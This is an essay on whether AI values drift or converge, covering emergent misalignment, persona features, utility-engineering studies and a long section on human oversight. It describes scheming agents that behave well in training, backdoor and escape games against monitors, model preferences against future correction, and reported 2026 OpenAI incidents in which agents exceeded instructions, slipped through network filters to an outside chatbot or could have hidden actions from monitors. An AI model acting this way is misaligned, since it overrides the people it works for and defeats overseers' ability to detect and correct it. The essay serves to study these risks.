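People who side with Millidge can answer that models learn character as well as facts from text. Someone who writes generously on one page will probably do so on the next, so a model that keeps track of a writer's character predicts the text better. Minder and colleagues call the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents a persona. On this view, pretraining (the long first stage of learning to predict text) gives a model many personas, and later training draws the assistant from them. A model that could reliably act like a kind person in every situation would do most of what developers want, whether or not it really cared, but pretraining also gives it unkind personas.

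### Narrow training that changed a model's character

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this spread of harmful behavior from a narrow task emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced this and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. They trained copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 questions in each field, with answers that were correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong. Wrong answers in any of the fields caused broad misalignment, while correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more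 misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

Wang and colleagues also rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers, and again found broad misalignment in many of the fields they tried. A reward is only one number per answer, so it could hardly have contained a description of a malicious character. They suggest that the training drew on something the model already represented. To look for it, they used a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features, and compared GPT-4o before and after the bad training. Among 2.1 million features, they found ten that strongly controlled the misalignment. Strengthening one of these, which they named the "toxic persona", made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better.

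Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the origin of such persona features in four openly available models. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the persona can be extracted from a model before any narrow training. So models seem to acquire character along with knowledge, as Millidge's argument requires, but training on a few thousand examples of bad car advice can bring out the wrong character.

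A model can still understand a value after its behaviour changes. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a 70-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. When the researchers added the original model's internal direction for honesty to the misaligned model, the rate fell to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method, and the model did better on an honesty test than the original had. Because the direction still worked, the training had apparently not erased what the model knew about honesty.

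Wang and colleagues found that just 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that this shows a model returning to its good character. Its experiments also showed almost immediate recovery at first, but traced most of the speed to differences in the length of the training answers. With lengths equalized, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery, and neither state was stable like the bottom of Soares's bowl.

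The size of the effect is also uncertain. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that many studies use a few dozen questions or fewer, and that the results depend on the judge and may reflect lost ability instead of bad intent. They tested eight models on 3,202 items after training them on 13 datasets. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no effect, so retraining alone doesn't explain it. But models with similar overall scores could misbehave in very different ways. Wang and colleagues found that data written by people, instead of generated for the purpose, caused broad misalignment only if the model was already slightly misaligned or had become slightly incoherent.

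### Values in the pretraining data

If models get their character from what they read, developers can try to change the reading. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each on about 500 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. They then described situations to the models and offered two actions, one of them misaligned. In one case, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any chat training:

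| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added stories made up only about 1% of the training text, but that was roughly 2,800 documents for each matching question. The improvement on questions without matching documents shows that the model hadn't just memorized answers. After identical chat training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good stories still chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on the good stories also scored up to four points lower on average across seven tests of general ability.

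These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and Tice and colleagues didn't put them through the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use. The good stories also didn't protect the models against emergent misalignment. Jose and Stastny cite work by Korbak and colleagues in which the benefits of similar training often disappeared after further training and didn't carry over to more realistic tests.

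Minder and colleagues tried something closer to an upbringing. They had a language model insert short first-person moral reflections, based on a written constitution, into about 10% of the pretraining documents. Some models trained on these reflections throughout pretraining, and others only near the end. On moral dilemmas that the training had not covered, the models that trained on the reflections throughout made fewer risky choices. The gap was about 4 percentage points for models with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points for models with 3 billion, which had also trained on five times as much text. If that trend continued, values would become easier to instil as models grew, but two sizes are weak evidence of a trend.

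The studies found different effects of timing. Minder and colleagues found that late reflections did not help on the dilemmas, while Tice and colleagues got most of their benefit from stories added in the last 1% of base training. They used different texts and tests, and no one has yet worked out which difference matters.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the values last. Training on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened them in every model, though the models with early reflections stayed ahead. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples recovered most of the loss. The chemistry training also left the models unable to answer a question with a single letter, so forgetting affects skills too. But a model that needs a lost skill for its work will fail until it relearns it, whereas more chemistry training would not have restored the values, so the researchers had to supply the safety examples.

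### How much autonomy each side assumes

Some people expect alignment more or less by default, because developers can aim training at the concept of human values that models already learn from text. A commenter on Byrnes's post added that models improve gradually, so developers can notice what is missing in one generation and add it to the training of the next.

Byrnes thinks much of the disagreement comes from different pictures of how AI will work. Optimists often imagine something like today's use, where a person sees each new idea the AI produces and can say whether she likes it. Pessimists imagine AI that spends a long time generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them without people, and so keeps creating situations its training never covered.

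To explain the second picture, Byrnes imagines a designer called Ev, who made human beings 100,000 years ago and wanted them to pass on their genes. She gave them sensible drives, such as a taste for sugar, tested them in the Africa of the time, and then left them alone. When she returns, she finds ice cream, video games, contraceptives and drugs that suppress the hunger she gave them. Humans haven't died out, and most still want children, so she may not be entirely disappointed, but she could not have predicted what they would come to want. Developers can watch their systems far more closely than Ev did, which Byrnes considers an important difference, provided that they keep watching.

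Byrnes replied to the commenter that gradual improvement in today's models comes from people, who supply new data and training methods. Humans, by contrast, went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with essentially the same brains and no outside help. Byrnes uses "sharp left turn" to mean the change to AI that can learn in that open-ended way, which need not happen overnight. He wrote in 2025 that publicly available models couldn't yet do this to any significant degree, so their good behaviour couldn't settle the question.

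Byrnes has a further objection to relying on human preferences. Governments permit and even fund research on dangerous viruses, though he thinks its risks far exceed its benefits. An AI that followed the preferences of the people involved would help them. If we want it to question those preferences, we can't also rely on them to keep its values right. He leans towards pessimism overall, but he thinks good motives might survive long autonomous work, though we can't safely assume they would.

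Evan Hubinger of Anthropic accepts much of the optimists' evidence. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he calls most current language models pretty well aligned. He considers it a close call whether he would trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, more than those of a typical person. But he thinks the hard cases haven't arrived yet, because people can still read what models do and tell whether it was wrong.

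In early 2024 Hubinger estimated the chance that each of three routes to misalignment would be catastrophic. He gave pretraining alone 5–10%, but has since lowered this to 1–5% because larger models have remained predictors of text and have not become agents with their own aims. He gave 10–15% to training that accidentally selects a bad persona. The bad personas found so far resemble villains from fiction and are easy to spot, but he expects more capable models to imitate what they predict a real superintelligence would do, including hiding its aims.

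He gave his highest figure, 20–25%, to reinforcement learning on long tasks such as running a company. Such tasks reward gathering resources and influence, and enough of this training may produce an agent with long-term goals of its own. Like the schemer in the counting dispute, the agent could then behave well in training to keep those goals. Training could no longer correct them, so the loss of correction that the argument predicts would happen during training itself. The understanding of people that Millidge describes would make this worse, because it would help the agent imitate good values more convincingly.

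*Broadening the training set for alignment* takes an intermediate position, accepting that some people apply their values to a new situation as soon as they understand it, and discusses how training could make AI do the same. A network trained on forks with three to five tines may fail on a fork with two, so the post recommends deliberately adding unusual cases to the training set. For an AI, these might include a user who argues persuasively that it should escape its developer's control, or an argument that its real goal differs from the one in its instructions.

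That would test alignment where it matters most, but the post also describes how it could fail. Suppose developers spend most of training rewarding a system for ruthlessly seeking power and for reasoning well, then train it at the end to conclude that it is a helpful assistant who would never seek power. A good reasoner might notice the conflict and decide that it had been mistaken about its goals. There is no settled account of what such a system's "true goal" would be, so developers could not be sure which part of its training would determine its behavior.

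## Whether reason, cooperation or empowerment could make values converge

Flawed training would matter much less if a system that started with slightly wrong aims moved towards better ones as it learned, much as the sceptic and the optimist moved towards the coin's true bias. Some writers think that moral reasoning, the rewards of cooperation or the general usefulness of having options could cause this shift. To replace supervision, any of these would have to give a system with bad values a signal that it noticed and cared about, and the resulting values would have to be good for people.

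### Contradictions as a signal

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. On their view, someone who sees nothing wrong with torturing animals for fun is mistaken, as Sam was about the coin. Better reasoning could then correct values as it corrects beliefs, and a very capable AI might become better than people at ethics for the same reasons it became better at mathematics.

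Realists can point out that mathematicians agree about much without doing experiments. They can also blame much moral disagreement on factual errors, self-interest and failure to think things through. Defenders of slavery, for example, relied on false claims about enslaved people, and few people would defend it in public now.

When careful thought changes someone's moral views, it often does so by exposing a contradiction. The philosopher Peter Singer gives a famous example. Most people think they should wade into a pond to save a drowning child even if it ruins their shoes. Many also think they needn't give the price of the shoes to save a child abroad, and that distance makes no moral difference in itself. If the gift would work just as surely, they can't consistently hold all three opinions. But the contradiction doesn't show which one to give up. They could decide that they should give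 the money, that distance matters, or that they needn't save the drowning child. The circular preferences over a car, a boat and a goat could also be made consistent in more than one way.

A realist would answer that these options aren't equally credible, since almost nobody can believe it's right to let the child drown. That is true of people, but their disbelief depends on a reaction they had before they started reasoning. A system without that reaction could leave the child in the pond without contradicting itself.

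### Where the starting points come from

The philosopher Sharon Street traces such reactions partly to evolution in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). People in very different societies judge that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should help those who have helped them. Street argues that ancestors with these tendencies left more descendants. If people had evolved more like lions, men might sometimes feel that the situation called for killing another man's children. She accepts that this account is partly speculative and that culture and reflection have also shaped people's values.

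She then asks realists how natural selection is related to moral truth. If they say there is no relation, then human values could match moral truth only by luck, like a boat that reaches Bermuda by drifting with the wind and tides. If they say that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive moral truths, they are offering a scientific hypothesis. A simpler hypothesis is that selection favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were true. Parents who cared for their children, for example, left more descendants. An animal benefits from noticing a predator or a fire because either can injure it, but a moral truth cannot. The simpler hypothesis also explains tendencies that many people now reject, such as treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group.

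Street considers the reply that reflection can correct mistaken moral judgements. She answers that people can test a moral judgement only against their other moral judgements and ordinary facts. If most of the judgements they began with were wrong, they are mostly comparing mistakes with other mistakes.

Realists have defended both sides of the dilemma. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the main objections to the idea that evolution tracked moral truth are flawed. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues from a single moral claim that realists can accept one side of the dilemma if the claim is true and the other if it is false. For example, if pain is bad, people who think so are right, even if evolution led them to think so only because avoiding injury kept them alive.

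These replies might defend human moral knowledge without helping much with AI. A language model has the advantage of learning from human writing, so it starts with many of the reactions that people reason from. Later training then shifts those starting points for reasons unrelated to moral truth, such as raters' liking for flattery or a reward for finishing a task. Street's objection to the compass therefore applies to a model reflecting on its own values, even if it fails against people.

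The moral truth might also be bad for people. Suppose it required everyone to create as much happiness as possible, and machines could produce far more happiness than humans can from the same energy. An AI that understood this and acted on it might take the resources that people need to live. A realist could say that people ought to accept this, but developers who want an AI that is safe for its users can't rely on moral truth to make it safe.

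### Knowing what is right and doing it

Philosophers disagree about whether a mind that knew a moral truth would have to be motivated to act on it. Internalists think that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without feeling some motivation to avoid it. Externalists think that someone could know that stealing is wrong and not care.

Internalism gives developers little reassurance. It holds that anyone who really believes stealing is wrong must feel some reluctance to steal, so a system without the reluctance lacks the belief. But that system can still know what an honest person would call wrong, predict who would object, and steal as competently as before. Internalists also usually accept that stronger desires can outweigh the reluctance, as they do in people who steal and feel guilty. A thief may lose nothing he wants by ignoring what he knows about stealing, unlike a gambler, who loses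 money by ignoring what he knows about a coin.

### When honesty pays

Cooperation offers a more tangible signal, because people stop dealing with those who cheat them. Suppose two traders regularly exchange sealed crates. Each can send a full crate or an empty one, and a trader's gain from each exchange depends on what both do:

| | Partner sends a full crate | Partner sends an empty crate |
|---|---|---|
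| Trader sends a full crate | 3 | 0 |
| Trader sends an empty crate | 5 | 1 |

A single exchange between two traders is a prisoner's dilemma. Each trader gains more by sending an empty crate, whatever the other does, but they get 3 each if both are honest and 1 each if both cheat.

Now suppose that after each exchange there is a probability δ of another, and that the partner is honest until someone cheats her, after which she sends only empty crates. The expected totals are

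always honest: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

always cheating: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Honesty does at least as well when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ ½.

| Chance of another exchange | Always honest | Always cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 75% | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| 90% | 30.0 | 14.0 |

A more forgiving partner is easier to exploit. If she only copies the trader's previous move, he can gain by cheating every other time unless the chance of another exchange is at least two thirds.

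The lost trade corrects any trader who wants the goods, whatever he wants them for. It may also change what creatures care about. Street cites the biological theory of reciprocal altruism, on which such dealings favoured ancestors who felt that they should return favours. So evolution could have turned returning favours from a useful policy into a real value, and repeated dealings might conceivably do the same for AI systems that learn from them.

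But the partner can only punish cheating that she notices. If she detects each empty crate with probability q, honesty pays only when

δ ≥ 1/(1 + q)

If she always notices an empty crate, the chance of another exchange again has to be one half for honesty to be worthwhile. If she notices only one in ten, it has to be about 91%. A trader who is good at hiding empty crates can therefore keep cheating at a profit, and getting better at hiding them makes honesty even less worthwhile.

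The result also depends on the two sides having comparable power. The partner's threat works because the trader gets only 1 when both cheat. A stronger trader may have other suppliers or be able to seize the goods. If he gets P when both cheat, and the other payoffs stay the same, he needs δ ≥ 2/(5 − P):

| Trader's gain when both cheat | Chance of another exchange needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
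| 2.5 | 80% |
| 2.8 | 91% |
| 3 or more | No chance is high enough |

An AI that relies on people to run power stations and make its chips has a lot to lose if they stop cooperating. If machines could do that work, it would have less to lose, even if its aims stayed the same. Any goodwill it had shown before then would be poor evidence of how it would behave afterwards.

Even the values that cooperation does produce can be narrow. Street suggests that people favour their own group partly because doing so directed help to those most able or likely to return it. If AI systems learned values the same way, they might come to care about whoever was useful to them, including one another, and people would have to stay useful to be included. (The section on law and markets discusses institutions that punish cheats on behalf of weaker parties.)

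### Increasing other people's options

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell argues that an AI could aim to increase people's ability to get what they want, a target that doesn't depend on people being useful. He argues that people with very different values would all like more health, wealth, knowledge and freedom of action, because these help with almost any goal. The AI would then not need a detailed model of human values.

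Researchers have a mathematical measure for this. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, defined an agent's empowerment as the amount of information it can send into the world through its actions. Cannell prefers a version that uses the state of the world after those actions:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here A is the agent's next few actions, S′ is the resulting state, p(a) is the probability that the agent chooses each sequence of actions, and I is the amount of information, in bits, that the state gives about the actions. If the outcomes don't depend on chance, the formula gives the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach.

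Suppose a woman stands in the middle of a corridor of nine squares and can step left, step right or stay at each move. In two moves she can reach five squares, so her empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. If a robot parks on the square next to her, she can reach only three squares, and her empowerment falls to about 1.58 bits. A robot that tried to maximize her empowerment would therefore get out of her way, without having to know where she wanted to go.

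Cannell describes experiments in which Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues found much the same thing. Their simulated assistant opened a door for another agent and stepped aside to let it reach a reward, without any information about that agent's goals. But when the assistant planned only a short way ahead, it blocked the other agent from entering a tunnel because that agent would have had fewer options inside. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) presents a method for training assistants in more complex settings to help a person reach many future states and have a strong influence on what happens.

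Reality helps this proposal more than it helps moral reasoning. If the robot thinks a door is unlocked and the woman can't open it, the robot's prediction fails, so it learns to judge her options better. If it wants to increase her options, this knowledge helps it do so. The locked door doesn't show the robot whose options it should increase. Cannell stresses that a selfish AI and an altruistic one could be almost identical and differ only in whose empowerment they maximize. He counts this as good news, because anyone who solved the technical problems of building one would have solved most of the problems of building the other. But the similarity leaves open whose options matter, just as the sign of a weight was open for the two robots that sorted photos.

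In a forum exchange about the sharp left turn, Cannell called empowerment a natural attractor for alignment, but he conceded that a more plausible version of Soares's argument would say that selfish empowerment is the stronger attractor. This seems right, because an AI benefits from having more money and computing power whether it wants to cure malaria or collect stamps. It benefits from other people having more only if they will help with its goal, so the condition about power from the trading example applies here too.

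Cannell also accepts that both kinds of AI would begin by gathering resources, so it would be very hard to tell them apart by what they said or did. He proposes watching them in simulated worlds and using interpretability tools, but then the correction would come from researchers.

It also isn't clear that maximum empowerment would be good for the people who received it. One commenter objected that an AI trying to empower him would have him accumulate resources and never spend them, and might brainwash him into caring more about power. Cannell agreed that the target favours saving over spending. He suggested having the AI value the near future more or use learned human values for short-term matters, which is why his title says "almost". He thought a very capable AI would do better to create wealth for someone directly than to brainwash them.

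The commenter's deeper objection was that the human values furthest from empowerment determine whether the future is worth having. Cannell thinks those values are the most likely to change anyway, and acknowledges that an AI that aims to empower a few particular people might try to end reproduction. If the AI has to learn the remaining values from people, the problems with ratings return.

### Whether models' stated preferences converge

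Tests of existing models might already show whether values converge, whatever the cause. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 18 openly available models and 5 proprietary ones on 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They made each model say which of two events it preferred. For most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they reversed the order of the events because some models tend to pick whichever comes first.

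They then gave each event x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen to fit the answers as well as possible under the formula

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if two events have average utilities of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time.

This formula predicted choices better for more capable models. The researchers also sampled sets of three events and looked for circular preferences. Random answers would make a quarter of the sets circular, but for the largest models the figure was below 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

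Mazeika and colleagues also compared each model's list of 500 utilities with the other models' lists. Models with higher scores on a broad knowledge test had more similar lists, a pattern the researchers call "utility convergence".

The researchers suspect that the cause is overlapping training data. Models that learned from much the same text would also share its mistakes, as they did with Colombian law. Some of the shared preferences were not good for people. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their preferences, though the researchers say this doesn't show that today's models actively resist such changes.

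### What happens when the questions change

Some of these preferences may come from the method. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of lives in different countries and found a similar ranking when GPT-4o had to choose. When GPT-4o also had a neutral option, it consistently valued the lives equally.

A model that is close to indifferent between saving lives in two countries can still have a ten-to-one exchange rate between them. Mazeika and colleagues assume that the utility of saving N lives in a country is a ln N + b. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 0.1 for both countries and that b is 0.23 higher for the favoured one. Ten lives in the other country then have the same utility as one life in the favoured country, because 0.1 × ln 10 is 0.23. But if each utility has a variance of 0.5, the model would choose the favoured country only 59% of the time when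 comparing one life with one life.

*Utility Engineering* checked whether wording mattered by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, relabelling the options, rephrasing the questions and placing them after long passages of code. The utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version hardly changed. But all the tests kept the events themselves the same.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took statements from the same collection and had a model write six variations of each, three less desirable than the original and three more desirable. They kept 100 of these sets of seven after people and another model had checked them. They then compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A model should choose a more desirable version over the same unrelated statement at least as often as it chooses a less desirable one.

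Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of these sequences passed, with a range from 10.1% to 80.1%. When the models compared two versions of the same event directly, they put them in the right order 97.3% of the time. So they generally knew which version was better but didn't consistently apply this when they compared the versions with something else. Coherence also didn't rise steadily with size in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, though letting the models reason before answering improved it:

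| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

A model fails this test if it chooses the fourth version 50% of the time and the fifth 48% of the time, even if the other versions are in perfect order. But a model that ignores the differences between versions passes, because its rate never falls. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80.1%, but its choices hardly varied between versions, so its score may partly reflect indifference. The 10.1% came from a model without chat training, which the researchers scored by a different method.

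Models did best on questions about life and species, and worst on religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text. If so, learning from more of the same text would not settle those questions, because people still disagree about them.

Other studies find that models' answers depend on the situation. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) reports that asking moral questions in several phrasings reveals inconsistencies that a single phrasing hides, and *Framing Matters* (2026) reviews earlier work in which equivalent wordings drew different answers. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) found limits to this flexibility. For instance, models defended independence as a principle when a prompt criticized it, but gave it less priority when the prompt put them under pressure.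 *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) concludes that a model's values are better described as a probability distribution that shifts with context than as a fixed point. On that account, two models with the same average values could act differently in the situations that matter most.

Stated preferences may not guide a model's work, either. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes offering models outcomes they had said they preferred. The offers didn't reliably change the quality of the models' essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, although urging the models to make an effort improved it. The paper suggests that alarming preferences that models show in forced choices are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. Reassuring preferences would be equally weak evidence of safety.

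An attractor should also bring a model back after a disturbance, which agreement between models doesn't test. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, raising its agreement from 73.2% to 90.6%. They did not check whether the model would return to its old preferences, or move towards better ones, as it learned about other things. The closest evidence is the chemistry training by Minder and colleagues, who had to add safety examples to undo most of the damage to their models' values.

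## Human oversight as a continuing correction of AI values

Minder and colleagues could repair the values that chemistry training had weakened because they had a test that revealed the damage and examples that reversed most of it. Developers do much the same with the systems they sell, looking for unwanted behaviour, retraining the model and looking again. If they kept doing this for as long as a system ran, they might correct its values in the way that failed predictions correct its beliefs. That depends on how many of the problems they notice and can fix.

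### Five steps between a fault and its repair

Suppose an AI agent handles a company's purchasing and needs a manager's approval for any order above $10,000. It starts splitting larger orders in two so that neither half needs approval. To correct this, someone has to observe the orders and recognize the fault, which is hard when each order looks ordinary by itself. The developers then have to find the cause. The agent may have misunderstood the limit, training may have rewarded it for completing purchases quickly, or it may understand the limit and not care. Clearer instructions would fix only the misunderstanding. The developers also have to change the model in a way that lasts and carries over to new situations. In Anthropic's experiment with a model that had learned to cheat, chat training improved its behavior in chats but not in longer tasks.

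Correcting a wrong belief takes most of these steps too, but the error often gives the system itself a reason to start. The model with the wrong logarithm had a program that didn't work, while the purchasing agent has no failure to investigate because its goods arrive on time.

Losses at each step of oversight multiply. If overseers see half of the agent's work and recognize 40% of the faults in it, they notice 20% of all faults. If they then succeed 80% of the time at each of finding the cause, changing the model, and making the change last, they correct about half of the faults they notice (0.8³ = 0.51). Each round of checking therefore removes about a tenth of the faults.

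### Oversight in the drift model

In the earlier drift model, a pull removes a fraction k of the distance x between a system's values and the intended ones at each step. For human oversight, k is the share of the deviation that people notice multiplied by the share of that which they correct. Let u be a steady push away from the intended values, such as a reward that favours finishing tasks over respecting limits. Leaving out the random noise,

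x becomes (1 − k)x + u

The system stops moving when the correction, kx, equals the push, so it settles at x = u/k. With a push of 0.01 a step:

| Noticed | Corrected | k | Distance after 10 steps | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| 2% | 100% | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| 2% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.0 |

After ten steps the three systems are almost equally close to the intended values, although the third will end up ten times as far from them as the first. A good early record is therefore poor evidence that oversight is strong enough.

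If the overseers are biased, as the raters were, and correct the system towards a point at distance b from the intended values, the system settles at b + u/k instead.

How much a system does between checks matters as much as how well it is checked. If it does ten times as much, the push per round rises to 0.1, and the system in the first row settles at 1.0 instead of 0.1. To get back to 0.1, its overseers would have to either notice and correct everything or slow the system down. Pausing a system is therefore also a form of oversight.

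### Weaker overseers and stronger systems

The share of faults that people notice will probably change as systems improve. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how by having language models play games against each other. One model, the Guard, tries to catch or stop another, the Houdini, which is trying to get past it. The researchers rated the models with Elo scores, as chess players do. If the Guard's score is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

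1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard 400 points behind therefore wins about one game in 11. Each model had one score as a Guard, another as a Houdini and a third for general ability, which came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. The researchers then fitted lines relating skill at each game to general ability, and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed when the Houdini was 400 points ahead in general ability:

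| Game | What the Guard does | Effect of more general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers talk and vote to find a hidden killer | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge chooses between two debaters with opposing answers | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor looks for sabotage hidden in a program | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
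| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping its company in a simulated story | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly | 9.4% |

The 51.7% win rate in debate is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. All these rates fall further as the gap grows. Stronger Houdinis did better in Backdoor Code, where the trend looks the most worrying, mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Among backdoors that worked, those from stronger models were no more likely to fool the Guard.

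Developers might close a large gap in stages. A trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the final system is 800 points above the first overseer, that each point of general ability adds one point to skill on either side, and that a Guard beats an equally able Houdini ten times out of 11. The formula of Engels and colleagues then gives these chances that every stage succeeds:

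| Stages | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 4 | 33% |
| 8 | 27% |

Each extra stage makes the checks easier but adds another one that can fail. If the Guard had no advantage over an equally able Houdini, a single check would succeed 1% of the time and two stages would do slightly worse. So staged oversight helps only with tasks where catching a fault is easier than hiding one.

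Engels and colleagues also consider what happens if a single failure means losing control permanently. With a 10% risk of failure on each occasion, the chance of still being in control falls below half after seven occasions. With a 1% risk, that takes 69. In the drift model, by contrast, an overseer who misses a fault can catch it next time. A company can cancel or return its purchasing agent's orders, but it may be impossible to recover a system that has copied itself to computers beyond its developer's reach.

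These percentages are not estimates of how well real oversight works. The researchers instructed the models to deceive, which they might not have done otherwise. The escapes took place in a role-play that another model narrated and judged, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. Real overseers can also restrict a system's access, examine its internal activity or switch it off. But according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has found a similar trend in its own models, which become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

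### What OpenAI caught in 2026, and how late

OpenAI's record for 2026 is a useful test of the loop because the company disclosed several failures in some detail. In July its agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, posted on 18 August, gives two reasons for concern, that attack and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be able to do critical damage by hacking.

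Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, in which automatic classifiers examine a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems to investigate. OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity that triggered a serious alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

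In a real case on 20 September, a model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog and used a gap in the network's filters to question an outside chatbot. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began a review three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours because the automatic stop that staff expected had not happened. OpenAI then halted this kind of work for 11 days. Overseers recognized the fault quickly and a mechanical failure caused most of the delay, so this is one of the easier kinds of lapse to fix. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes a control OpenAI has since built that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

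Other faults took much longer to become known. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that some agents found developer keys for Department of Education data, and that others took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The agents apparently reached no private information. Transluce, an outside evaluator, said that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had also tried and failed to hack into the Department of Education's site. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

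By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company had been reviewing its models' activity since July, so much of this was probably discovered only in retrospect. Two safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

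A long list of incidents doesn't show whether oversight works, because it contains only the faults that someone noticed. A second, independent search would help estimate how many faults went unnoticed. Suppose the company's monitors find 30 faults in a month's records and an outside team finds 20, ten of which the company also found. The company caught half of what the outside team found, so it probably caught about half of all the faults, which would make about 60 in total. If some faults are hidden from both searches, the company's true share is lower.

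OpenAI has since arranged for more outside searches, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, where Bushnaq works, will examine models during training. OpenAI chose these firms and controls their access, unlike in a legally required audit.

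### Containing a system and correcting it

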